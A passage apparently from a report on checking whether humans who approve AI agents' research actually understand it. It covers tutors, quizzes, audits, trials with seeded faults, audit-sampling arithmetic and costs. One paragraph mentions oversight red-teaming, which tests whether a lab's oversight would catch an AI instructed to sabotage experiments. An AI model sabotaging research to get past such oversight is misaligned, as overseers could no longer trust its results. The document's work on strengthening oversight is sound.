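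With the tutor, approvers make more correct decisions overall, and they would probably say it helped. But they catch half as many flawed results as they did without it, and sign-off exists to stop those results. Anyone testing a tutor therefore needs to report its effects on sound and flawed work separately.

### Making the tutor more independent

Using a different model as the tutor is an obvious precaution, but how much it helps depends on how many mistakes it shares with the model that produced the research. In the invented example, approvers without a tutor catch 6 of 10 flaws. Suppose tutored approvers catch 9 of 10 flaws when the tutor recognises the flaw and 2 of 10 when it shares the mistake. Tutoring then catches more flaws only if the tutor shares fewer than about 43% of the first model's mistakes. A second copy of the same model could easily share more than that, and so might a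 model from another company if both picked up the same bad practices from the same published code.

Independence also depends on what the tutor reads first. The AI graders in Ipeirotis and Rizakos's oral examinations agreed much more after reading each other's reasoning. A tutor could likewise lose its independence by reading the author model's account. It should first write its own account from the plan, code and logs, then show the approver where the two accounts differ.

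Another remedy is for a separate AI to teach the approver the case against the result. In the filtering example, it could argue that the filter doesn't work and point to the lines in the log that support this. Bodkin and colleagues cite research on AI-written critiques as an aid to human reviewers, but they do not accept AI review as a replacement for human understanding. An AI told to find faults will usually find some, and a weak but persuasive objection could lead an approver to refuse good work. Every objection should therefore come with a check that could settle it, such as having the agent train four more models on unfiltered data.

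Access to raw evidence helps only if the approver decides what to open. A tutor that picks the log entries could quote the winning run and the unfiltered one accurately and leave out the rest. The approver should start from a complete list of runs, then choose and inspect some before hearing the tutor's interpretation.

Reading before using the tutor may reduce how much people learn. In the microeconomics trial, students who had to read for ten minutes before they could use the tutor gained 0.13 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance, compared with 0.34 for those who had it throughout. But the textbook was correct, so the trial could not show whether reading first protects people from a tutor's mistakes. None of the other tutoring trials described above tested that either, and none tested whether a tutor from a different model or an argument against the lesson would protect them.

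Making approvers feel responsible has some experimental support. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues in which people who saw themselves as accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. A tutor that ends the session by recommending approval weakens that sense of responsibility, because the approver can then treat the decision as partly the tutor's. A better design would leave out the recommendation and have the approver write down, before the unaided test, the strongest reason they have found not to sign.

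## Testing whether a check catches hollow approval

An organisation that introduces a quiz, an explain-back or a tutoring session needs to find out whether people who understand the work pass and people who don't fail. It also needs to find out whether approvers who understand bad work refuse to approve it. A check can do one without the other. The engineer in Case B passed the audit after sending out a report with an exclusion that they admitted they couldn't justify. And a quiz that doesn't measure understanding could still reduce bad approvals if it makes people slow down.

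Counting completed checks doesn't show whether they catch hollow approval, though it is a tempting substitute for testing them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses this problem under the EU's AI Act. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that the person overseeing an AI system has had training and has a stop button, but not that they would notice a bad output. The alternative is to have overseers monitor the system for a while and record whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. This takes money and expertise, and it may need repeating when the system or the staff change.

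### Sensitivity and the false-fail rate

Suppose that 20 of 100 approvals are hollow and 80 are informed, and that a check fails 14 of the hollow approvals (a sensitivity of 70%) and 8 of the informed ones (a false-fail rate of 10%). Of the 78 that pass, 6 are hollow. The check has reduced the share of hollow approvals from 20% to about 8%, but more than a third of the approvals it failed came from people who understood the work.

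The table compares this case with one where the same check runs in a better-informed organisation and only 10 in 100 approvals are hollow.

| | 20 of 100 hollow | 10 of 100 hollow |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow approvals failed | 14 of 20 | 7 of 10 |
| Informed approvals failed | 8 of 80 | 9 of 90 |
| Failures that are mistaken | 8 of 22 (36%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Passes that are still hollow | 6 of 78 (8%) | 3 of 84 (4%) |

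In the better-informed organisation, most approvers who fail the check do understand the work, even though the check is no less accurate there. A single failure is therefore weaker evidence that an approver lacks understanding when the team generally understands its work.

Sensitivity also depends on how much hollow approvers know. The earlier quiz of five questions and three attempts has a sensitivity of 99.7% for approvers who guess blindly, but 91% for those who have skimmed the report. An organisation that tests its quiz only on people who know nothing about the work will overestimate its sensitivity.

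Measuring either figure requires another way to tell who understands the work, and no perfect one exists. A practical substitute is to compare groups whose understanding should differ, such as people who have worked on an experiment for weeks and people who have read only its abstract. A check that can't tell these groups apart won't detect subtler differences. The questions must be equally hard for both groups, so Balepur and colleagues, in *(Im)Paired Programming*, reviewed samples from their agent users and chatbot users separately.

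### The Rostock experiment

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* reports an experiment, run from the University of Rostock, that compared how well people find faults in code they know to different degrees. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. The experiment used three small programming tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each participant wrote one program by hand, wrote another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the third.

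In this crossover design, every participant works under every condition, so the comparison doesn't depend on one group having better programmers. The researchers also hid the experiment's purpose until the programs were finished, because people expecting a comprehension test might have studied the code more closely than usual.

Each program had to pass the researchers' tests. The experimenter then added four seeded faults (errors placed on purpose to see whether people find them) to each of the participant's two programs. The participant also received a ready-made solution to the third task with five faults in it. The faults were small changes to the logic, such as adding one to a number or reversing a condition, and the programs still compiled. Participants had to find the faults without running the code or consulting an AI.

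| | Wrote it by hand | Wrote it with AI | Had not seen the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Adjusted time per fault found | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Markings that pointed at correct code | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times are adjusted for factors such as the task, the order and the participant's experience. All the differences between the times are statistically significant, though the difference between handwritten and AI-assisted code is barely significant.

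About one marking in eight in unseen code was a false alarm (last row). People who knew the code less well missed more faults and objected more often to code that was fine, so better understanding might reduce wrong refusals to sign off as well as wrong approvals.

Part of the advantage came from memory. Participants said they had found 59.3% of the faults in their handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the code they had written with AI. Someone who approves an agent's work has no original to remember, so the unseen code is closest to their situation. Participants missed a third of the faults in that code even though they knew it contained some.

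Before the search, participants rated how well they understood each of their own programs on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per fault. But everyone gave their handwritten program a 4 or 5, and 27 of 33 did the same for their AI-assisted one. Because nearly all the ratings were this high, the scale cannot identify many hollow approvals.

Participants who kept more of the assistant's code and pasted more of the task description into their prompts took longer per fault. This was an exploratory analysis of 35 people, but it fits the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Ten participants, including one who described the procedure as "tests pass, zap, done", admitted checking the AI's code only superficially.

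The experiment provides limited evidence about research approval. Each task required a single short function, whereas a research contribution may include thousands of lines of code, several datasets and a chain of reasoning. The assistant was Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. When given only the description of the grading task, it consistently failed on the first try, so people had to engage with its code. A current agent would probably succeed immediately, giving people less reason to read the code. Nobody had to make an approval decision, so the experiment did not test whether someone who finds a fault would delay a colleague's release because of it.

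The experiment also provides little separate evidence that people who understand a program better find more of its faults. The researchers measured comprehension by how many faults people found and how quickly, and their only other measure was self-ratings. It would be easy to repeat the experiment with a short quiz before the search and check whether the scores predict how many faults each person finds. This would test the quiz itself, at least on small programs.

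### Making people think before they accept

A comprehension check may help even if it measures understanding badly, because it interrupts the approver. Such interruptions, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, stop a person from accepting an AI's output straight away, for example by withholding its recommendation until the person has committed to their own answer.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which forcing reduced people's deference to AI more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when verifying the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. But three versions of forcing did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 participants' judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It failed particularly among people who do not enjoy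 effortful thinking.

The task people are given during the interruption seems to matter. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that an AI had supposedly just produced. Three of the plans contained a seeded error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. Participants judged whether the output was ready to use, answered some questions about the plan, and then judged the output again. One group had to say what the AI must have assumed in choosing a particular step. Another group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked a button to proceed.

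The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Adding the what-if questions did not help and may have made things worse, yet participants thought the what-if questions were more useful. An organisation therefore shouldn't choose between checks by asking approvers which they prefer, or assume that a longer check is better. None of the questions had right or wrong answers, so the study tested them as a way to make people think, not as a way to find out what people knew.

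No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a comprehension check changes which research people approve. The closest is *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), an experiment with students on a data science course. Each student wrote a short proposal for a data analysis and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it, four sound and four deliberately flawed. The four flaws were an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of the possible results, and a structure that did not suit a proposal.

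In the main comparison, 129 students had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and a randomly chosen half also had to write a brief reason for every decision.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median decision time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
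| Median decision time, other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Having to give reasons reduced students' acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points. Their acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but the rise could easily be chance. This is encouraging, since a check that only made people suspicious would have lowered acceptance of both.

In an additional group, students could accept all the suggestions with one choice, and 32% did. Among students who handled the suggestions one at a time, 31% accepted them all, so the extra clicks did not make students think more. Splitting a research approval into eight checkboxes would probably do just as little to make researchers think.

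The written reasons were often poor. Students who accepted flawed suggestions wrote things like "worth adding", and some repeated the same phrase several times. Of those who rejected the invented theory, 18 objected only that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, while 14 questioned whether it was true, so a rejection doesn't prove that someone has found the fault. Tao and colleagues also point out that having to give reasons helps people use what they already know but teaches them nothing, so it may mostly benefit those who were well prepared. Writing a paragraph of reasons won't give an approver the expertise to judge an experiment.

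The experiment differs from sign-off in other ways. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so only the difference between the groups is informative. The exercise was ungraded, nobody else depended on the result, and nobody marked the reasons, so the students did not have to pass anything.

### Does accountability help?

An approver who expects questions from an auditor may read the work more carefully, even if the auditor never comes. Bodkin and colleagues expect this secondary benefit from comprehension audits, based on the 1996 study by Mosier and colleagues.

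That study is useful evidence, but it concerns people who felt accountable. Some approvers will not feel accountable just because their organisation announces that they are, particularly if nobody they know has ever faced an audit. Conscientious people may also both feel more accountable and check more, in which case the announcement would change little. To test whether it helps, an organisation could tell a random selection of teams that their next approvals may be audited, then compare the faults they catch with those caught by other teams.

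### A trial that would settle the matter

The trial would need researchers who regularly approve other people's or agents' work, and a set of research packages for them to review. Each package would contain a report, the code, the data and the logs. Some packages would contain one seeded fault serious enough to justify a refusal, and the rest would be clean. The organisers would randomly assign each approver to one of three groups:

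- **Plain sign-off.** Approvers review the package as they normally would, then approve or refuse it.
- **Comprehension check.** They review the package, take the check and then decide.
- **Extra time.** They review the package and spend as much additional time on it as the check takes, then decide.

The organisers would record how many flawed packages people approved, how many clean packages they rejected, and how much time everyone spent, including whoever ran the check. Approvers who fail the check should still make a decision during the trial, so that the organisers can see whether they approve more flawed packages than those who pass. This comparison directly tests whether the understanding that the check measures leads to better decisions.

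The trial needs the extra-time group because any check also makes people spend longer on the work. In the student experiment, participants who gave reasons took more than twice as long to decide, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from that of the extra time. These invented results show how misleading a trial without this group could be.

| Group | Flawed packages approved | Clean packages refused | Approver's time per package |
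|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sign-off | 60% | 10% | 30 minutes |
| Extra time | 45% | 10% | 50 minutes |
| Comprehension check | 42% | 13% | 50 minutes |

The check reduces wrong approvals by 18 percentage points compared with plain sign-off, but 15 of those points come from the extra time. It also leads people to refuse a little more clean work. In this case the organisation should drop the check and give its approvers another 20 minutes instead. If the extra-time group had approved 58% of the flawed packages, nearly all of the reduction would be due to the check.

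Tao and colleagues suggest a different comparison, in which the control group spends the time on a writing task that involves no evaluation. That would show whether thinking about the decision matters more than a mere delay. An organisation would learn more by letting the control group spend the time reviewing the work, since it could offer approvers this extra time instead of a check. Some people will waste the time, and if the check does better only because it prevents this, that is still an advantage. A record of which files people opened would help explain the result.

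The person who writes the check must not know where the faults are. If the seeded fault is a script that counts unparseable answers as honest, a question about unparseable answers gives it away, and the trial would then measure the effect of the hint rather than the check. Approvers should explain their refusals so that the organisers can tell who found the seeded fault and who objected to something else. They should do this only after their decision is final, because asking for reasons beforehand would change the decisions, as it did for the students.

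Approvers who know that half the packages are flawed will search much harder than they would at work. It is better to tell them only that quality varies and to keep flawed packages in the minority, though the trial then needs more reviews. A fourth group could be told to expect a check that never takes place. Any improvement in that group would come from feeling accountable, and would suggest that occasional checks can give an organisation part of the benefit.

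### Choosing the seeded faults

The results of such a trial depend heavily on which faults the organisers choose. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers examined five short functions, each with one planted bug. At first the functions' own documentation gave the reviewers the information they needed. When neutral descriptions replaced it, the reviewers still found three of the bugs every time because the code contained clues. In another function they objected to a different point every time and declared the faulty calculation correct, since nothing in the code indicated which method it should have used. This was a tiny study without human reviewers, but a person can notice the same clues. If every fault is obvious, all three groups will catch them and the check will look useless. It will also look useless if nobody could find the faults from the materials provided.

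A good fault can be found by an expert with plenty of time, but not by someone who has only read the report. The organisers can first try each fault on a few people of both kinds. They also have to supply the evidence that would reveal it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that 83% of 24 automated research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. An approver with only the report and the code could not have discovered how many answers the honesty script had failed to parse.

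A trial of comprehension checks should also include faults that make the result look the way everyone hoped, because approvers have the least reason to look for these. *There must be an error here!* (2025) describes an experiment on whether people search harder for mistakes when a result surprises them. Participants read about six trials of similar education programmes, all with positive effects, and then analysed data from a hypothetical one. The dataset recorded missing test scores as 99, so anyone who treated these as real scores got the wrong answer. The researchers arranged for this mistake to produce either an expected or an unexpected result.

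The clean packages need as much care as the flawed ones. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), an AI auditor raised objections to scientific code that had passed the benchmark's tests. In a sample of 20 objections, some identified real discrepancies between the code and its specification, while others arose from contradictory instructions or weak tests. If a supposedly clean package contains a real fault, the organisers will wrongly count it as a mistake when an approver notices the fault and rejects the package. Independent experts should therefore examine every rejection of a supposedly clean package before the organisers score it.

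An organisation could also seed faults in its ordinary work, where people behave as they usually do. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, oversight red-teaming, which tests whether a laboratory's oversight would catch an AI instructed to sabotage experiments. They note that the proposal focuses more on automated oversight than on the understanding of the people involved. Seeded faults would extend the test to those people. Someone would have to keep a secret list of the faults and remove each one before anybody built on the work, so that the test didn't corrupt real research.

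### When a pilot finds few failures

The first real evidence may come from a pilot, which is simpler than a trial. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of comprehension audits at a frontier laboratory, with at least 22 audits if the organisers expect one in ten to end in failure. They recognise that very few teams may fail, which would be ambiguous because the staff might understand their work well or the audits might be bad at detecting people who don't.

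An audit's failure rate alone can't show whether hollow approval is rare or the audit usually misses it. In one imaginary laboratory, 2% of contributions have hollow approval and the audit detects 90% of them. In another, 20% have hollow approval and the audit detects 9% of them. In both, the audit of a randomly chosen contribution has a 1.8% chance of finding hollow approval (0.02 × 0.9 and 0.2 × 0.09). If the audit never fails a sound approval by mistake, each laboratory has a 67% chance of completing 22 audits without a failure. Managers at both would then receive the same reassuring report, although hollow approval is ten times as common in the second laboratory.

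More audits of the same kind would estimate the 1.8% more precisely but would not show which two numbers produced it. Agreement between auditors would not show this either, since two auditors can agree on a pass because both missed the same gap. The pilot would also count minor gaps in understanding, which should be more common than failures and so give the organisers more data. But an auditor who overlooks serious gaps will probably overlook small ones too, so a low count would have the same two explanations. Bodkin and colleagues accept that their pilot could establish only whether the audits are reliable, feasible and affordable.

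The pilot could test the audit itself by including some people who are known not to understand the work. For example, researchers from a neighbouring team could spend an hour reading the summary of a contribution and then attend the audit in place of the people responsible for it. The auditors would know that some audits involve stand-ins, but not which ones. If they passed half of the stand-ins, a low failure rate among the real teams would be very weak evidence that those teams understood their work. The same rate would be much better evidence if the auditors failed nearly all of the stand-ins.

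This would require changing the procedure, because auditors normally compare attendees' names with the development history. Someone else would have to do that, and the auditors could not already know the people they examined. A few stand-ins would also give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. Even if there were ten stand-ins and the auditors failed them all, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as about 75%.

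The stand-ins would also be easier to catch than many real hollow approvers, who have followed the project for weeks and know its vocabulary. A better stand-in would be a colleague who has attended the team's meetings but never opened the code or the logs. If such colleagues fail the audit and the people who did the work pass, that shows the audit can detect the kind of approver it was designed to catch.

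## Budgeting the time and choosing how much to check

Even an accurate check is useless if approvers have no time for it. Before choosing one, an organisation should find out how much work its approvers already have to approve. It should then count all the hours the check will take, including the time approvers will spend studying to pass it.

### The load that approvers already carry

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in ten months. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

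The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The changes were also longer, with a median of 61 lines instead of 35.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
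| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

As the review load grew, the median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals were surely well informed, but the records would look the same if the reviewer had been too busy to understand the change.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. This is a reasonable argument against spending more time on human understanding, at least for ordinary software, where users complain when something breaks. It is less convincing for research. If a report wrongly concludes that a training method made a model more honest, there may never be a crash or a complaint to reveal the mistake. The study also covers only one company, which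 was keen on AI and did not limit its use.

Reviewers may also spend their time differently when an AI wrote the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities by how much time they took, with 1 taking the most. Understanding a change's purpose from its description had an average rank of 2.98 for human-written pull requests and 4.01 for AI-written ones. Running the code took relatively more time for AI-written pull requests, with an average rank of 4.91 compared with 5.98 for human-written ones. These rankings don't measure minutes spent, but they suggest that a comprehension check would compete with testing for reviewers' time.

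### What a check costs

The cost of a check has five parts, which differ greatly between a question gate and a comprehension audit.

| Part | Question gate | Comprehension audit |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | An AI writes the questions; a person should check the answer key | Auditors read the work and its history |
| Taking the check | Minutes for one approver | Up to ninety minutes for several people |
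| Grading | Automatic, apart from disputes | Auditors grade each topic and write a report |
| Delay | The approval waits for a pass | Dependent releases wait if the team fails |
| Study | Whatever the approver still needs to learn | The same, ideally before the original approval |

Most of the available figures for how long a check takes are time limits that designers chose, such as the ten minutes in PR Quiz. Measured times are available for the AI-led oral exams at New York University, which averaged 22 and 30 minutes.

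In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) gave 31 researchers, mostly PhD students, one quiz about a paper of their own and another about an unfamiliar paper. Each quiz had a 15-minute limit and eight questions, six of which needed written answers. An AI wrote the questions and graded the answers. The average score was 49.7 out of 100 on people's own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen own-paper score will be higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score about 90% of the time.

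The 15-minute limit was too short for some authors. Three ran out of time on their own papers and scored only 10.4 on average, and time pressure came up in 20 of the 31 interviews. One participant had spent half the time on the first question. Payan and colleagues recommend that a real version have more questions and a longer limit, but drop the multiple-choice questions, which did little to separate authors from non-authors. Leaving these out of the scores raised the 90% figure to 93%, so removing questions can sometimes make a quiz more accurate.

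Automatic grading takes time that is easy to overlook. Payan and colleagues report a false-fail rate of about 20% at best, which they blame mainly on rigid grading. If an organisation gave such a quiz for 50 approvals a week and every approver understood the work, about ten would still fail. If each mistake took half an hour to sort out, that would add five hours a week. Two of the study's participants pointed out that supervising the quiz also takes time.

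### The audit pilot's estimates

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that their proposed pilot of 22 comprehension audits would take about three months. Two external auditors would spend about two weeks getting to know the laboratory, then jointly conduct about two audits a week. The pilot would require roughly 1,000 hours of work from the auditors and 150 from laboratory staff, an average of about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit.

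These are projections, since nobody has run the pilot. Of the 150 staff hours, 132 are for four people to attend each ninety-minute meeting. The estimate excludes onboarding the auditors, giving them access to internal systems, studying beforehand, fixing any problems the audits uncover, and delays to releases. The pilot itself would not block any releases. It would record whether auditors can prepare within the time allowed and how much time participants report spending, so it should at least produce better figures.

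Two auditors spend three hours between them in a ninety-minute meeting, so more than 40 of the 45 hours go on other work, such as monitoring the laboratory's projects, reading the contribution and writing the report. Shortening the meeting would therefore save little time. Auditors who already know a team's code could prepare faster, but Bodkin and colleagues want them to rotate between teams, presumably because familiarity can make people less independent. An organisation could compromise by replacing one of the two auditors at a time.

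A quiz takes far less time than an audit. Suppose each quiz takes ten minutes and applies to 50 approvals a week. Approvers would spend about 8 hours a week on quizzes, or 108 hours over 13 weeks for 650 approvals. One audit takes about as much time as 300 quizzes, counting both auditors and staff. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a ten-minute quiz on every pull request would take each developer about seven hours a month, or roughly one working day.

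### Delay

A ten-minute quiz can delay work by much more than ten minutes if approvers are already busy. Suppose reviews take an hour on average and fill 80% of the time that an approver has set aside for them. If work arrives irregularly and some reviews take much longer than others, a standard formula for queues gives the average time from arrival to approval:

average time = average review time ÷ share of reviewing time left free

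When one-hour reviews fill 80% of an approver's reviewing time, the average time from submission to the end of review is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 hours of that reviewing time. Adding a ten-minute quiz to each review raises the load to about 93% and the average to 17.5 hours. For an approver who was only 40% busy, the same quiz would raise the average from 1.7 hours to 2.2. An organisation should therefore free up some of its approvers' time before it introduces a check, because otherwise the backlog will create pressure to drop the check.

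The company in He and colleagues' study shows how a backlog can change what gets reviewed. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human review with comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times recovered more fully only because more pull requests skipped this kind of review. A manager who looked only at the overall average could have concluded that review had become more efficient.

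Explain-backs also require finding a time when everyone is free, which can delay approval. An audit after approval avoids this delay unless the team fails the audit, but by then other people may already have built on the work.

### The study needed to pass

The largest part of the time a quiz adds may be the time people need to understand the work. Suppose that 10 of the 50 weekly approvals are hollow, and that each of those approvers would need another two hours to understand what they are signing. If the quiz works, those 10 people will spend a total of 20 hours on work they had been skipping, which is more than twice as long as all 50 people spend taking the quiz.

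An organisation needs to budget time for approvers to study the work as well as take the quiz, even though they should have been studying it anyway. If it budgets only for the quiz, approvers will be tempted to cram or have an AI answer the questions. If approvers spend no more time on the work after the quiz is introduced, either they already understood it or the quiz isn't catching those who don't.

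How much study an approver needs depends heavily on what they already know. Payan and colleagues sent participants the unfamiliar paper a day in advance. One participant had an AI walk them through all of it and still scored 1.3, compared with 51 on their own paper. Another recognised the paper as relevant to their field, prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6, close to the 53.1 they scored on their own paper. These are only two people, but their results show why a fixed allowance, such as an hour per approval, would be too much for some approvers and too little for others.

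Approvers who had no part in the work will usually need more time to understand it. An organisation can save time by choosing approvers who followed the project, but they may be less willing to question it.

It can also ask for fewer approvals. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and monitoring which code people no longer read. Labelling a minor change as reviewed only by AI is more honest than having someone sign off without properly reviewing it, and takes none of the approver's time.

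### How many audits it takes to find a failure

An organisation that can't afford to audit everything can audit a random sample. Let *p* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. If the results are independent, the chance that *n* audits all end in a pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To make this at least *d*, the organisation needs

*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

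If 10% of contributions would fail, a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure requires ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) = 21.9, or 22 audits. This formula reproduces the table that Bodkin and colleagues use to plan their pilot.

| Failure rate | 50% chance of a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula slightly overstates the number of audits a small organisation needs. If 4 of its 40 contributions would fail, 17 audits are enough for a 90% chance of finding one, because each contribution that passes leaves fewer sound ones to pick from. The sample has to come from the whole organisation, because auditing 22 contributions by the same team reveals little about other teams, which may work quite differently.

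A random sample can also miss a small team. If a team produces 3% of the contributions, 22 random audits have about a 51% chance of including none of its work. This gap could be serious if the team runs the safety evaluations. Bodkin and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, in which auditors draw some contributions at random from each part of the organisation.

If all 22 audits end in a pass, the organisation can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 13%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate were 12.7%, all 22 audits would still pass about 5% of the time.

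### Correcting for mistakes in the audit

In the formula, *p* is the share of contributions that fail the audit, which is not the same as the share with hollow approval. If *h* is the share with hollow approval, *s* the audit's sensitivity and *f* its false-fail rate, then

*p* = *hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*.

Suppose 10% of contributions have hollow approval and the audit detects 60% of them without ever failing an informed team. Each audit then has only a 6% chance of failing, and the organisation needs 38 audits instead of 22 for a 90% chance of seeing a failure. With the same 60% detection rate, 22 passes in a row would be compatible with hollow approval of up to about 21% of contributions.

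Audits can also fail teams that understand their work. If every team fully understands its work and the false-fail rate is 5%, 22 audits will produce at least one failure about 68% of the time (1 − 0.95²²). An organisation that treats a single failure as evidence of a wider problem would then probably raise a false alarm.

The table combines the two kinds of mistake. Both columns assume 22 audits and a false-fail rate of 5%, and the second also assumes a sensitivity of 60%.

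| Result of 22 audits | No hollow approval | 10% hollow approval |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 failure | 68% | 91% |
| At least 2 failures | 30% | 69% |
| At least 3 failures | 9% | 41% |

Waiting for three failures would avoid most false alarms but miss the problem more than half the time. It may be better to have a second pair of auditors independently grade a recording of each failed meeting, and count only the failures they confirm. If the two pairs' mistakes were unrelated, the chance of at least one confirmed failure would be about 5% if no approvals were hollow and 58% if 10% were. In practice, both pairs would see the same nervous answers and might misread them in the same way, so the real improvement would be smaller. The extra grading would take little time, since there would be only two or three recordings.

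### Checking everything, a random sample or the riskiest work

Suppose an organisation makes 650 approvals in 13 weeks, of which 65 are hollow. It could give everyone a weak quiz that catches 40% of hollow approvals and wrongly fails 20% of informed ones. Or it could conduct 22 audits, which catch 60% of the hollow approvals they examine and wrongly fail 5% of the informed ones. It could choose which approvals to audit at random or by warning signs, and 30% of the approvals with warning signs are hollow. The hours for the audits come from Bodkin and colleagues' projections, and everything else is invented.

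| Method | Hours, without study | Hollow approvals caught, on average | Informed approvals failed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz on all 650 | 108 | 26 | 117 |
| 22 random audits | 1,150 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 22 audits chosen by risk | 1,150 | 4.0 | 0.8 |

To block a particular bad result, an organisation has to check that result before anyone relies on it. Random audits are a poor way to do this, because any one hollow approval has only about a 2% chance of ending in a failed audit. Giving everyone even a weak quiz works much better. Its main drawback is that it wrongly fails 117 people, but a colleague could hold a 20-minute explain-back with each of the 143 people who fail. That would take about 95 hours, counting both people's time, and the quiz and explain-backs together would still take less than a fifth of the time the audits need.

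But the quiz would let 39 hollow approvals through, and approvers who learn its style may pass more easily over time. An explain-back before sign-off is worth the extra hours for the few results that could do serious damage, such as a safety evaluation that decides whether a model is released. The organisation should choose these results by their consequences, even if the team behind them has an excellent record.

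Random audits are better for finding out whether understanding is declining across the organisation. People can't predict which work the auditors will pick, and the results represent everyone's work, not just the projects that looked suspicious. But 22 audits a quarter can reveal only a large decline. An organisation would need about 200 audits a quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20% between two quarters, at the usual significance level. That would take more than 10,000 hours a quarter, by Bodkin and colleagues' estimates.

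Quizzes can help track understanding, because 650 scores a quarter are enough to show a fairly small change. The organisation would have to keep the types and difficulty of questions as constant as possible, or it might mistake an easier quiz for better understanding. A few random audits could then test whether people with good scores understand their work.

Choosing whom to audit by risk finds more failures for the same effort, provided the warning signs predict failure. Bodkin and colleagues suggest looking at code reviews and at researchers' conversations with AI agents. These could show how precisely researchers specify what they want, how much they question the agent, how long they spend inspecting its output and whether they correct its documentation. Nobody has yet shown that these measures predict who will fail an audit. They may also become less useful once people know about them,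 since it is easy to ask an agent a few extra questions or comment on every pull request.

Bodkin and colleagues propose selecting some audits by risk and others at random. While preparing an audit, auditors could drop it if they found good evidence of understanding or judged the risk to be low, and would explain why in a short report. They could not drop a randomly selected audit, because removing the cases that looked fine would make the organisation seem worse than it is. For the same reason, the organisation should report the two groups' failure rates separately. In the example, 22 audits chosen by risk would produce about five failures, a rate of more than 20%, although only 10% of all approvals were hollow.

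## Acting on a failed check and choosing who runs it

When an approver fails a quiz or an explain-back before signing, the work stays unapproved. The approver can study it and try again, or hand it to someone who knows the subject better. A failed audit is more disruptive because it comes after sign-off, when other teams may already be using the result. Somebody must decide what to stop, who has to fix the problem and when work may resume. People waiting for a release will press for lenient answers, so the organisation should settle these rules before the first audit.

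### Grades and holds

Bodkin and colleagues propose three grades. A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examine. It gets a conditional pass if its gaps are noncritical or result from a colleague's departure. It fails if it has even one critical gap, or a general pattern of weak understanding in an important part of the work.

The grades and what follows from them give an audit six possible states.

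| State | What happens to the work | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | It continues | The team may follow the auditors' recommendations |
| Conditional pass | It continues | The responsible manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | Development stops, as does any release that depends on the work, including internal use | A senior executive must see that the team remedies the failure by a deadline |
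| Unable to assess | The same hold as for a failure | The hold lasts until the team attends an audit meeting |
| Appeal pending | Existing restrictions stay in force | A review board rules on the appeal |
| Remediation verified | The restrictions end | Work resumes |

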